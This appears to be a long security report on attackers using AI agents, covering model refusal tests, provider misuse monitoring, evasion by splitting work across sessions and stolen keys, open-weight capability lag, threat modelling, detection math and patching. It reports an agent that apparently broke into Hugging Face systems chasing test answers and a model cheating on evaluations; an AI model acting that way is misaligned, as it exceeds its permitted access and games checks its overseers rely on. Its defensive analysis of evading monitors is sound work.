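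The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the safety nonprofit SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test. Anthropic's tests found that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But the security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in its simulated attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

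*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The report does not give a compliance rate.

Firms that compare models by published safety scores should check whether the scores cover agents. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones. The index tests proprietary models through their developers' services and open-weight models without filters, which is close to what a motivated attacker would encounter. But it does not yet cover malicious tool calls, the harmful actions an agent takes through software,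 which are listed as a later addition. The index is meant to help people choose a model, and a good score does not mean the model is useless to attackers.

Researchers wrote the requests used in all of these tests. Talos recovered sessions from attackers' machines in which real operators asked models for help, and most of the operators got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. A model receives text and usually cannot check who is typing or who owns the target machine.

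The model refused some requests for help with attacks, but not reliably. One operator, who may have been a legitimate tester for at least part of the time, left records of 64 sessions. In one, the model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and in another it refused to build a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions, it helped with password attacks, one of which tried about 1.9 million passwords without success. Another operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly once the tool's real purpose became clear, but by then it had delivered a basic version.

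Talos gives no refusal rate and does not say how many sessions it examined, so its findings cannot be compared with CAISI's percentages. Its sample may also make refusals look less effective than they are, because an attacker whose requests were refused at the start would have left little for Talos to find.

### Judging one request at a time

Trained refusals and filters both mostly assess each request on its own. This works poorly against intrusions because many of the steps are also routine administration. Staff list the accounts on a network, test whether a password works and copy databases every day, and the request itself does not contain the information needed to tell them from an intruder. If one in a thousand requests to list a network's accounts came from an intruder, a filter could stop that request only by also blocking the 999 legitimate ones.

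The sequence of requests can reveal an attack that no single request would. A request to list accounts looks more suspicious if the same customer has just asked for help getting into the server and next asks to move its contents elsewhere. An attacker who divides the work among separate sessions removes this context from each one. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that ran intrusions unattended with more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had refused.

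In Anthropic's data on GTG-1002, Guru and colleagues counted 30 techniques from a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The median account in their study used 16, but several accounts they rated low-risk used more than 30. They gave GTG-1002 the highest possible risk score because its harness joined the techniques into a complete operation. A provider looking only at the list of techniques would have had little reason to single out the group.

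Account monitoring can reconstruct the sequence if all of it passes through one company. Stolen access makes it easier for an attacker to spread the work over several. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who broke into an AI vendor's testing system and took its keys to several providers' models. These keys are codes that let software use a hosted model and charge the key's owner for it. Anthropic shares findings with other companies, but usually only after an investigation. No provider sees the whole conversation while the attack is under way, and the target sees none of it.

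### What refusals and monitoring achieve

Refusals still slow attackers down. In the sessions Talos studied, the operator who gave up on a censored model had first spent a long time trying to persuade it. That operator later copied a database with more than 1,300 users, so the refusal only delayed the attack. The operator with the televisions had little programming skill and had to keep coaxing the model to fix its own tool. For someone like that, refusals may be enough to make the project fail. A skilled attacker loses less because they can write the missing code themselves or run another model.

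Refusals and access limits may also keep attackers away from the strongest models. In the cyber operations Anthropic reported for December 2025 to August 2026, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which are more capable and more heavily guarded. The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. These findings are consistent with the restrictions working, but Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

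Monitoring helps in a different way, by letting a provider see an operation from the attacker's side. A provider may have the attacker's tools, its list of targets and the files it stole, while a target has its own logs and perhaps a few unfamiliar addresses. When Anthropic investigated a suspected Russian espionage group, it found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, scouting and live operations. A provider with this information can close the attacker's accounts, and it or the authorities can warn organisations that have noticed nothing.

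The largest published set of such cases comes from Guru and colleagues, who analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Users increasingly asked for help with work inside a network they had already entered, though this was still uncommon, and only 54 of the 832 used Claude for lateral movement.

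The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, so it does not establish that attackers in general became more dangerous. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, which leaves out everyone Anthropic missed and everyone who used a model without a provider watching. Still, the study establishes that hundreds of people got far enough with a hosted model for investigators to reconstruct how they were using it for attacks. The model's trained refusals, increasingly supplemented by filters, had not kept them out, and Anthropic had to ban them.

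Developers often ban attackers only after the damage is done. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker got inside at least 14. The attacker ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, mixing the requests with those of the keys' owners. In another case, criminals stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

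Stolen keys are the only part of this that a firm can partly control, because the key may be its own. An intruder who finds one of the firm's keys gets computing at the firm's expense, and the attack appears under the firm's name in the provider's records. Anthropic advises customers to protect these keys as carefully as the credentials for their live systems. Doing so could deny an attacker one source of access, but it does not give the firm control over the model that attacks it.

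Anthropic says it disrupted every operation in its report. Outsiders cannot check how many others it missed, and banned attackers may have continued with another company's model or one on their own machines.

### How much a restriction is worth to the target

If a provider makes its best model completely useless for attacks, attackers switch to the strongest model that will still help them. The target benefits only to the extent that the replacement is less capable of attacks than the restricted model would have been. That benefit disappears once an unrestricted model becomes as capable, and there is no benefit at all if the replacement can already break into the firm.

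UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a chain of 32 steps leading to the attacker's goal. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the chain. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models, tested with their filters switched off, reached 28.5. The difference of 11.5 steps is a rough estimate of what those filters would withhold if they worked perfectly.

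An average is a poor guide to a particular firm's risk, though. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can repeat an attack or try it on many companies. The simulated network was easier than a real one in some ways, since it had no active defenders and did not penalise noisy behaviour. Still, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. Restricting a better model does very little to protect such firms. Many of the intrusions recorded in 2025 and 2026 relied on default passwords and old flaws, which the available models could already exploit.

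A well-defended firm has more to gain from keeping attackers away from the most capable models, because an attacker may need an exploit that weaker models cannot write. In the same evaluation, Kimi K3 failed to write an exploit that ran arbitrary code through any of 41 flaws in V8, while the most capable models succeeded on an average of 20. If the only way into a firm is a new and difficult exploit, denying attackers those models could prevent the intrusion, at least for a while.

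That advantage may already have shrunk. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, weeks after the Kimi K3 tests. Anthropic had it attack flaws in Chrome, and Tom's Hardware reports 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. The set-up was different, so these results cannot be compared directly with Kimi K3's. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and was calling for regulation at the time. Irregular's simulated attacks suggest a larger gap in longer operations. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

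The delay helps if defenders use it to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets software developers use a Mythos-class model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But UK AISI found that open-weight models had moved closer to the best closed ones since 2025, with GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. The institute warns in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* that this leaves defenders less time to prepare.

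The displacement argument makes restrictions look weaker than they are, because it assumes that attackers can switch models without any drawbacks. Attackers have kept using Claude even though alternatives existed, which suggests they thought it was worth the risk of a ban. Running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power, as Tom's Hardware points out. An attacker could rent the machines, but the rental company might notice and cut them off. Switching seems to have few drawbacks, however, for attackers like those using ARTEX, who mostly ran cheap Chinese models anyway.

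Restrictions on hosted models might also slow the development of the alternatives. Developers sometimes train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, a process called distillation. If a provider's filters block answers about exploits, nobody can use those answers to train a copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on exploits. This is an inference from one model's results, and GLM-5.3's performance soon afterwards suggests that developers can acquire the skill in other ways or get around the filters.

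Pushing attackers off hosted models also makes them harder to detect. Attackers who run a model on their own machines may have a less capable agent, but no provider can monitor them. A firm that might have received a warning from Anthropic would have to discover the intrusion itself. Whether defenders are better off overall depends on how much weaker the replacement model is, and they fare worse as it approaches the hosted model's capability.

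An agent that escapes from a developer's test may be running on the developer's strongest model, with safeguards the developer chose to relax, so there is no capability gap to protect the target.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

The displacement argument would be much weaker if developers could release open-weight models that stayed restricted. Researchers have tried to train models so that later changes to the parameters are less likely to remove the refusals, or so that removing them also damages the model's other abilities. This is difficult because an attacker has a private copy and unlimited attempts to find a single method of alteration that the developer failed to anticipate before release.

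Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model without refusals still lacks the information needed to help. This is more promising for specialised subjects than for hacking, because finding and repairing a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Removing that knowledge would make the model worse at the programming work most customers want. An agent can also look up information that was left out of its model's training data.

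The problem appears far from solved in the leading open-weight models. Tom's Hardware reports that after Anthropic altered GLM-5.3 to remove its restrictions, the model refused 6 per cent of harmful requests, and a smaller version refused 14 per cent. Alteration can make a model less capable as well as less restricted, so these refusal rates don't show how useful the altered versions would be in an attack. CAISI did not test altered models, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

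Some companies would rather accept this risk than have governments ban open-weight models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had used an open-weight model that month after hosted models blocked its investigation. A safeguard that still worked after someone altered the model could make misuse harder and keep some of the benefit for defenders, if it could distinguish investigators from intruders better than today's filters do. But it would apply only to new releases, and anyone who has already downloaded GLM-5.3 can keep using that copy.

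## How to build a threat model for attackers who use AI agents

A threat model is a written account of what a firm needs to protect, who might attack it, how they could get in and what would happen if they did. Firms use it to decide which defences to pay for and which risks to accept. Infosecurity Magazine recommends a common method in which the firm asks what it is running, what could go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did enough. The method also works for attacks that use AI agents, but some answers change, especially about who would bother to attack a mid-sized firm and how long the firm has to react.

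### An example for a mid-sized firm

A hypothetical manufacturer of industrial pumps with 400 employees has a Windows network, a web shop and a cloud account, and its engineers log in remotely to maintain pumps at customers' plants. A first version of its threat model could fit in a small table.

| Asset | Way in | Likely attacker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain administrator accounts and backups | Exposed software, such as a print server | Criminals who attack everyone running a vulnerable version | Encrypted machines, stopped production, a ransom demand |
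| Customers' orders and card details | A flaw in the web shop | Criminals who sell data | Fraud, legal notices, lost customers |
| Pump designs | Reused or leaked staff passwords | Spies for a state or a competitor | Loss of a technical lead, perhaps unnoticed for years |
| Remote access to customers' plants | An engineer's laptop or login | Anyone whose real target is a customer | Break-ins at customers, claims for damages |
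| Cloud account and keys to AI models | Keys left in code or on a server | Thieves of computing power, or a rogue agent | Large bills, attacks made in the firm's name |

Small firms often leave attackers out of such a table because they can't see why anyone would choose them. That reasoning is weaker against AI agents. The agents in the PaperCut campaign started from a list of exposed servers, and many of the victims were in education. For mass attacks like that, the pump maker should judge its risk by what it exposes to the internet rather than by how interesting it is to attackers. Spies still choose their targets selectively, though. The operator of the Cairn espionage campaign favoured the semiconductor supply chain, so the pump designs would be at greater risk if the firm supplied chip factories.

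The firm should describe consequences in units it can check, such as days of lost production or the number of customers it would have to notify. It should also estimate how soon after a break-in each consequence could occur. The firm may have only minutes to stop the theft of a password file, but it may have days to stop a spy who wants every design.

### Whether the firm is a route to something else

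The attack on Hugging Face prompted the last two rows of the table. Infosecurity Magazine argues that security chiefs should ask what an attacker could achieve by going through their firm. OpenAI's agent was apparently after test answers, but along the way it got far enough that it could have reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with anything the company publishes, but an intruder with that access might also have been able to reach the company's users.

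The magazine suggests adding "unspecified AI agents" to the list of adversaries. Nobody can predict such an agent's goals, so the firm rates the danger by what the agent could reach, what privileges it would gain, which outside systems trust the firm, and what it could do from there. Credentials, source code, cloud computing and connections to customers are useful to an agent even when obtaining them isn't its goal.

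This is an opinion piece built around one incident, but attackers with human operators also use firms to get to their customers. The agent in Operation Snowball went through a telecommunications provider towards the organisations it hosted, and Storm-0940 compromised a backup service used by many other companies. The pump maker would therefore benefit from listing its connections to customers even if no rogue agent ever attacks it. For each connection, it should record who can use it and what the customer's systems would let that person do.

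### What ATT&CK and ATLAS contribute

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a free catalogue of techniques that intruders have used in real attacks. It groups them by purpose, such as stealing credentials or moving between machines, and suggests ways to prevent or detect many of them. The pump maker can use it to write out an intruder's path from its print server to a domain administrator account, then list the steps that its logs would miss or that would alert no one.

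MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection (text planted to change what a model does) and tampering with training data. The pump maker needs ATT&CK to model an outside agent attacking its network, and ATLAS to model attacks on any AI system of its own, such as a chatbot in the web shop.

Because AI agents mostly use old techniques, ATT&CK covers most of what they have done so far. But a list of techniques is a poor measure of danger, as Anthropic found with GTG-1002. A defending firm also has to estimate how capable the attacker's model is, how many attempts the attacker can make, and how fast each one proceeds.

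### How capable an attacker to plan for

A firm can estimate what unrestricted models will soon be able to do by looking at what today's best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, can do. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The lag was six to ten months in tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

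UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also says its set-up probably slightly underestimated the open-weight models. The networks have no active defenders, so the results indicate whether a model can carry out an attack, not whether anyone would notice it.

Later estimates for GLM-5.3 are similar. The Straits Times reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the model about four months behind leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its higher estimate on an index compiled by the research institute Epoch AI.

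The gap seems wider on long operations, since GLM-5.3 completed only three of the 13 scenarios in Irregular's late-October test. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the model used an initial foothold to reach internal services, coordinated work across several machines and repaired its own tools. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that closed models did far better in separate tests, with one completing all 12 scenarios. According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out eight months later, so it could lag closed models by up to that long on long operations.

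Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had memorised in training contributed to the answer. Such tests may therefore overstate how well a model finds flaws in software it has never seen, such as the pump maker's own web shop.

A November test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED article, reports that a DeepSeek model achieved 73 per cent of the objectives on two simulated networks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved partners can use, achieved 81 per cent. In the harder scenario, the models had to break into one company to reach another, the danger in the fourth row of the pump maker's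 table. DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of the 31 objectives there, and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

Another November test measured only the search for flaws in web programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the planted flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, which matched or beat five closed models. A Security, the company that ran the test, used the models inside its own product, so the results may not carry over to other harnesses. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a result closer to a real attack, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

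Together, the tests support planning for a lag of four to seven months, and perhaps slightly longer for attacks that require many dependent steps. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag holds, attackers could start running a model with similar hacking skills on their own machines between January and April 2027. UK AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Kimi K3 partly matched those jumps by the summer, when it completed the 32-step simulated network attack once in ten attempts. But TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the two best closed models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times.

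Attackers can make up for some of the lag in open-weight models by spending more. The security research group Lyptus measures models by how long a human would need to do the tasks they can handle. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are also about 5.7 months behind closed ones, so they can handle tasks about half as long. But when Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process five times as much text, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. If open-weight models respond similarly, an attacker with a larger budget could do more with them than the lag suggests.

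The firm should revisit the estimate about every six months, because a threat model reviewed once a year could be two generations out of date. The firm should also allow for an agent escaping from a laboratory's test, in which case there may be no lag.

### How distillation passes on capability

The lag depends partly on how much developers of open-weight models can learn from closed ones. Through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, a developer can give a new model some of the stronger model's skill without access to its parameters.

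A model trained on a stronger model's answers doesn't acquire most of the stronger model's safeguards. Filters, account monitoring and access limits are outside the stronger model, so they aren't part of its answers. Trained refusals appear only in answers where it refused, and the new model's developer can leave those out of the training data. That developer may add its own safeguards, but if it releases the model with open weights, anyone who downloads it can remove them.

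In September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said distillation was at the core of how these companies build models. They alleged that DeepSeek had targeted Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024, that Moonshot had taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus.

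The agencies said the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that hid where requests came from. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* quotes them as saying the companies spread requests across providers "to avoid single-point detection". Attackers who split an intrusion among several models can avoid detection in the same way. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of directing them.

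None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The agencies want to protect an American lead, so their account is not neutral. The security company Graphistry had suggested in June that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but this was an unproven suspicion. Z.ai did not respond then either.

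A firm does not need to settle the dispute to build its threat model. If the accusation is right and American providers block distillation, the lag may grow. If they fail, new attack skills will probably keep spreading within months. Developers of open-weight models can also hold back a release, but so far such delays have been short. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

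The agencies recommended that providers quietly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that a customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. A defender that sends a hosted model thousands of security questions could be mistaken for a distiller.

### The chance that an attack goes unseen

Once an attacker's model can complete an attack, the firm's safety depends on detecting it. Suppose the attack has n steps and the firm detects each one independently with probability d. The chance of missing one step is 1 − d, so the chance of missing all of them is (1 − d)ⁿ. The 32-step network gives a realistic value of n for an attack on a small company.

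| Chance of detecting each step | Chance that all 32 steps go unseen | Chance that at least one of 100 attempts goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 19% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 8% |

Even weak detection at each step makes a single attack likely to be caught. If a firm has a 10 per cent chance of detecting each of an attack's 32 steps, it catches more than 96 of every 100 intrusions. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 97 per cent chance of getting through undetected at least once (1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰⁰). At the price Vals found for DeepSeek, those attempts would cost $200 to $300 in model use. Raising detection to 20 per cent per step cuts the attacker's chance from 97 to 8 per cent, because the improvement applies at all 32 steps of every attempt.

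The 97 per cent figure is correct only if every unnoticed attempt reaches its goal. With Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds unnoticed falls to about 29 per cent. That chance will rise as models become more reliable, even if the firm's detection stays the same.

The firm can estimate d by hiring testers to carry out an authorised attack and counting the steps that staff respond to. If staff respond to three of 32 steps, d is about 9 per cent, although one test gives only a rough estimate. An alert counts as a miss if nobody reads it because it arrives among hundreds of false alarms.

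### Shared blind spots and shared warnings

The formula underestimates the chance of missing an attempt if the firm tends to miss several steps for the same reason. Suppose that in one attempt out of ten, the agent finds a path through machines that keep no logs. The firm misses every step of those attempts and still detects 10 per cent of steps in the others. The chance that an attempt goes unseen is 10 per cent plus nine-tenths of 3.4 per cent, or about 13 per cent. This is almost four times the original figure, although the firm's average detection rate per step has fallen only from 10 to 9 per cent.

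Many firms buy the same security products, so if an agent finds a way past one, the same method may work at every firm that has set it up the same way. Operators already look for gaps in protection. Vapor Panda's operators, for example, looked for machines that lacked CrowdStrike's software.

Detecting one attempt can protect a firm against later ones. In the calculation above, a detected attempt has no effect on the next. If the attempts instead come one after another, and the first detection lets the firm close the route for good, the attacker's chance of succeeding unseen falls from 97 per cent to 3.4 per cent, because the first attempt has to escape notice.

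The same reasoning applies when an attacker tries 100 firms once each. If the firms don't share what they find, about three of them will miss the intrusion. If the first firm to notice can warn the others in time, most of them can fix the vulnerability before the attacker arrives. But no warning between companies travels as fast as the first PaperCut break-ins did, so warnings help more against slower campaigns and against attackers who come back with the same tools.

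### Testing the assumptions with Lohn's models

After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that attackers who adapt at large scale threaten defence in depth, the practice of putting several defences in an intruder's way. CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises his warning. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) finds mathematically that defence in depth can survive if defenders strengthen it.

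Lohn's simplest model has n independent defences, each of which fails with probability p, and N independent attacks. The chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. This is the formula for unseen attacks, with p in place of 1 − d. In Lohn's example, ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time limit five attackers to a 0.1 per cent chance of a breach. About 25 such defences would limit a million attackers to roughly the same chance. The number of attacks needed to get through grows exponentially as the firm adds defences.

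Lohn then considers attackers who learn. They eventually break every defence, and each defence an attacker breaks stays broken for that attacker, but every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice. If each attempt has a probability p of breaking a defence, an attacker fails n(1 − p)/p times on average before breaking all n defences, and must go undetected each time. With 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5 per cent chance of detection per failed attempt, the chance that even one of 100,000 attackers succeeds undetected is less than 5 per cent. Doubling the detection rate reduces this to about one in 100 million. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rely on Lohn's work to argue that even modest improvements in detection are very valuable.

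Because the formula is exponential, a firm that overcounts its independent defences can greatly underestimate its risk. If only ten of the 15 defences are independent, Lohn's formula gives the same 100,000 attackers a success rate above 99 per cent. A mid-sized firm could easily make this mistake by counting its antivirus program, access rules and backups as three defences, when an intruder with a domain administrator account might be able to switch off all of them.

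Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because a widely shared secret might reach the defenders. The assumption is plausible for rival criminals, but it doesn't fit hundreds of agents working for one operator, which can all read the same record of what failed, like the one in the PaperCut tooling. If the firm detects and blocks one of these agents, the others still have the information it gathered.

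Another assumption is that the firm removes an attacker it detects and repairs everything the attacker broke. This may be possible inside the network. At the firm's public website, blocking one address does little to stop an attacker who has others, so the attacker loses almost nothing by trying again. Because detection at the website can't be expected to end an attack, the pump maker should count the defences an attacker would still face after getting in.

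Some of Lohn's simplifications favour the attacker. He gives every defence the same strength, which is the worst case for the defender at a given average strength. He also ignores that a patch installed because of one attacker stops others who use the same flaw. His models therefore support adding independent defences and improving detection, but a firm should not use their percentages to forecast its own risk.

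### Whether the firm can respond in time

Detection helps only if the time the firm takes to detect the attack and respond, counted from the first break-in, is shorter than the time the attacker takes to reach the goal.

When the PaperCut agents succeeded in becoming domain administrator, it took them between five and 144 minutes. Suppose the pump maker's software raises an alert after three minutes, an analyst opens the alert 20 minutes later, and confirming the attack and disconnecting the server takes another 15 minutes. That response takes 38 minutes, which would have been fast enough to stop the slowest of those intrusions but not the fastest. To stop a five-minute intrusion, the firm would need software that disconnects the server automatically within two minutes of the alert.

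Working hours also matter. The mass attack began at 4:30 a.m. New York time. If the agents reached an American firm in the first few minutes and its security staff started at eight, the staff would have arrived too late even if the agents had needed the full 144 minutes.

These figures come only from organisations where the agents succeeded, so they don't describe a typical firm. Domain administrator access is also just one possible goal. An attacker might steal useful passwords sooner, and encrypting every machine would take longer, so the firm should apply the time condition separately to each consequence in its threat model.

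The detection formula should count only the steps that leave enough time to respond. In the intrusion that Sysdig recorded, an alert on the first command would have left the victim more than an hour, while an alert at the gateway would have left less than two minutes. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of detection and only the first 16 of 32 steps leave enough time, the chance of missing the attack rises from 3.4 per cent to about 19 per cent.

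Lohn's model of delay also shows the effect of relative speed. If an intruder must pass ten defences, and the defender takes as long on average to discover the intruder as the intruder takes to pass one defence, the intruder has about a one in 22,000 chance of passing them all. If the intruder becomes ten times faster and the defender does not, the chance rises to 37 per cent.

The firm can also slow the attacker down. Lohn suggests requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave and locking accounts after failed logins. A better model does not speed up a person's approval or the encryption of a disk. For the pump maker, requiring a second employee to approve every new domain administrator could delay a five-minute intrusion until morning, unless the agent can get around the rule or approve the request itself with a stolen account.

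## Reducing what an agent can reach: patching, credentials and agent identity

A firm decides which of its systems outsiders can reach and what each password gives access to. These controls work the same way whichever model is attacking, because they act on the agent's requests and logins. Some keep the agent out, and others slow it down enough for the firm to respond.

### How quickly a firm has to patch

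Patching, or installing a software maker's fix for a flaw, blocks intruders from using that flaw to enter a network. It also disrupts later stages of an attack if the intruder relies on old flaws inside the network. An agent whose exploit fails against a patched system tries another flaw or another target.

According to GreyNoise's timeline, the agents in the PaperCut campaign developed exploits within 70 minutes and broke into a real organisation less than three hours later. The attacker started four days after PaperCut issued the fix, so anyone who had installed it by then was safe from this campaign. But SC Media reports that the flaws were already being exploited when the fix came out, so other attackers may have been faster.

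Broader measurements also show attackers speeding up. The security company Rapid7 measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that the median fell from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. The first attacks came sooner, because CISA adds a flaw only once it has evidence of an attack.

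Synack, which sells security testing, estimates that the gap between discovery and exploitation is a matter of hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). ThreatCluster's *AI Accelerates Vulnerability Exploitation*, an automated news summary, reports that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 53 days in 2024 to about eight hours in 2026. That is a weak source for such a large change, and the eight hours are hard to reconcile with Rapid7's five days unless the two figures cover different flaws or events.

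The evidence conflicts on whether defenders are patching faster. Synack found that the average time to fix a flaw fell by about 47 per cent in 2025. ThreatCluster cites a Verizon report in which the median time to fix known-exploited flaws rose to 43 days, and the share of organisations that fully patched them fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Synack's figure covers flaws of every severity, which may explain part of the difference. If Verizon's median applied to PaperCut, a typical organisation would have finished patching on 9 October, 38 days after the mass attack began, and one that patched twice as fast would still have finished more than two weeks after the attack began.

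No firm can install every fix within four days. ThreatCluster counts more than 48,000 newly reported flaws in 2025, or about 130 a day, though most are in products a given firm doesn't use. The pump maker from the threat-modelling example should fix flaws in internet-facing software first, then those that would let an intruder become a domain administrator.

Patching also takes staff, because someone has to check that the fix doesn't break anything. PYMNTS's *Hackers Use AI Agents to Do Hacking for Them* (2026) reports that Bank of America assigned 1,000 contractors and 3,000 employees to repair flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos and other models. A firm with 400 employees has to rely on automatic updates, or on cloud versions of products, which the maker patches. If it uses cloud versions, it also depends on the maker's security.

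### When a fix has to wait

Sometimes a flaw has no fix, or installing the fix would stop production. An application firewall is then usually the least disruptive emergency measure, because it blocks requests that match the attack while the service stays open. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut agents at one server this way. But the firewall needs a rule that matches the attack, so it may miss attacks on a flaw nobody has reported. An agent that finds the server's direct address may also be able to bypass the firewall.

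If the firm can't filter the attack, it can restrict the service to known addresses, switch off the vulnerable feature or disconnect the machine. These measures all disrupt business more than filtering does. If the pump maker closes its web shop, it loses orders, and without remote maintenance, a customer's broken pump may stay broken. In factories, even automatic filtering can be too risky. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that operators of industrial control systems can't use some common blocking tools, because a blocked message could disrupt a physical process.

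A rough calculation can help a firm decide whether to take a system offline. Suppose closing the web shop costs $20,000 a day and a break-in would cost $2 million. Closing it for two days is worthwhile if this lowers the chance of a break-in by more than two percentage points. The danger to an exposed PaperCut server was probably much greater than that. At one stage the agents had a list of 1,005 possible targets, and they eventually compromised 440 installations. The list kept changing, so the two numbers don't give a success rate. The firm should make this calculation in advance and decide who may disconnect what, because staff won't have time to find a director if the decision comes up at 4:30 in the morning.

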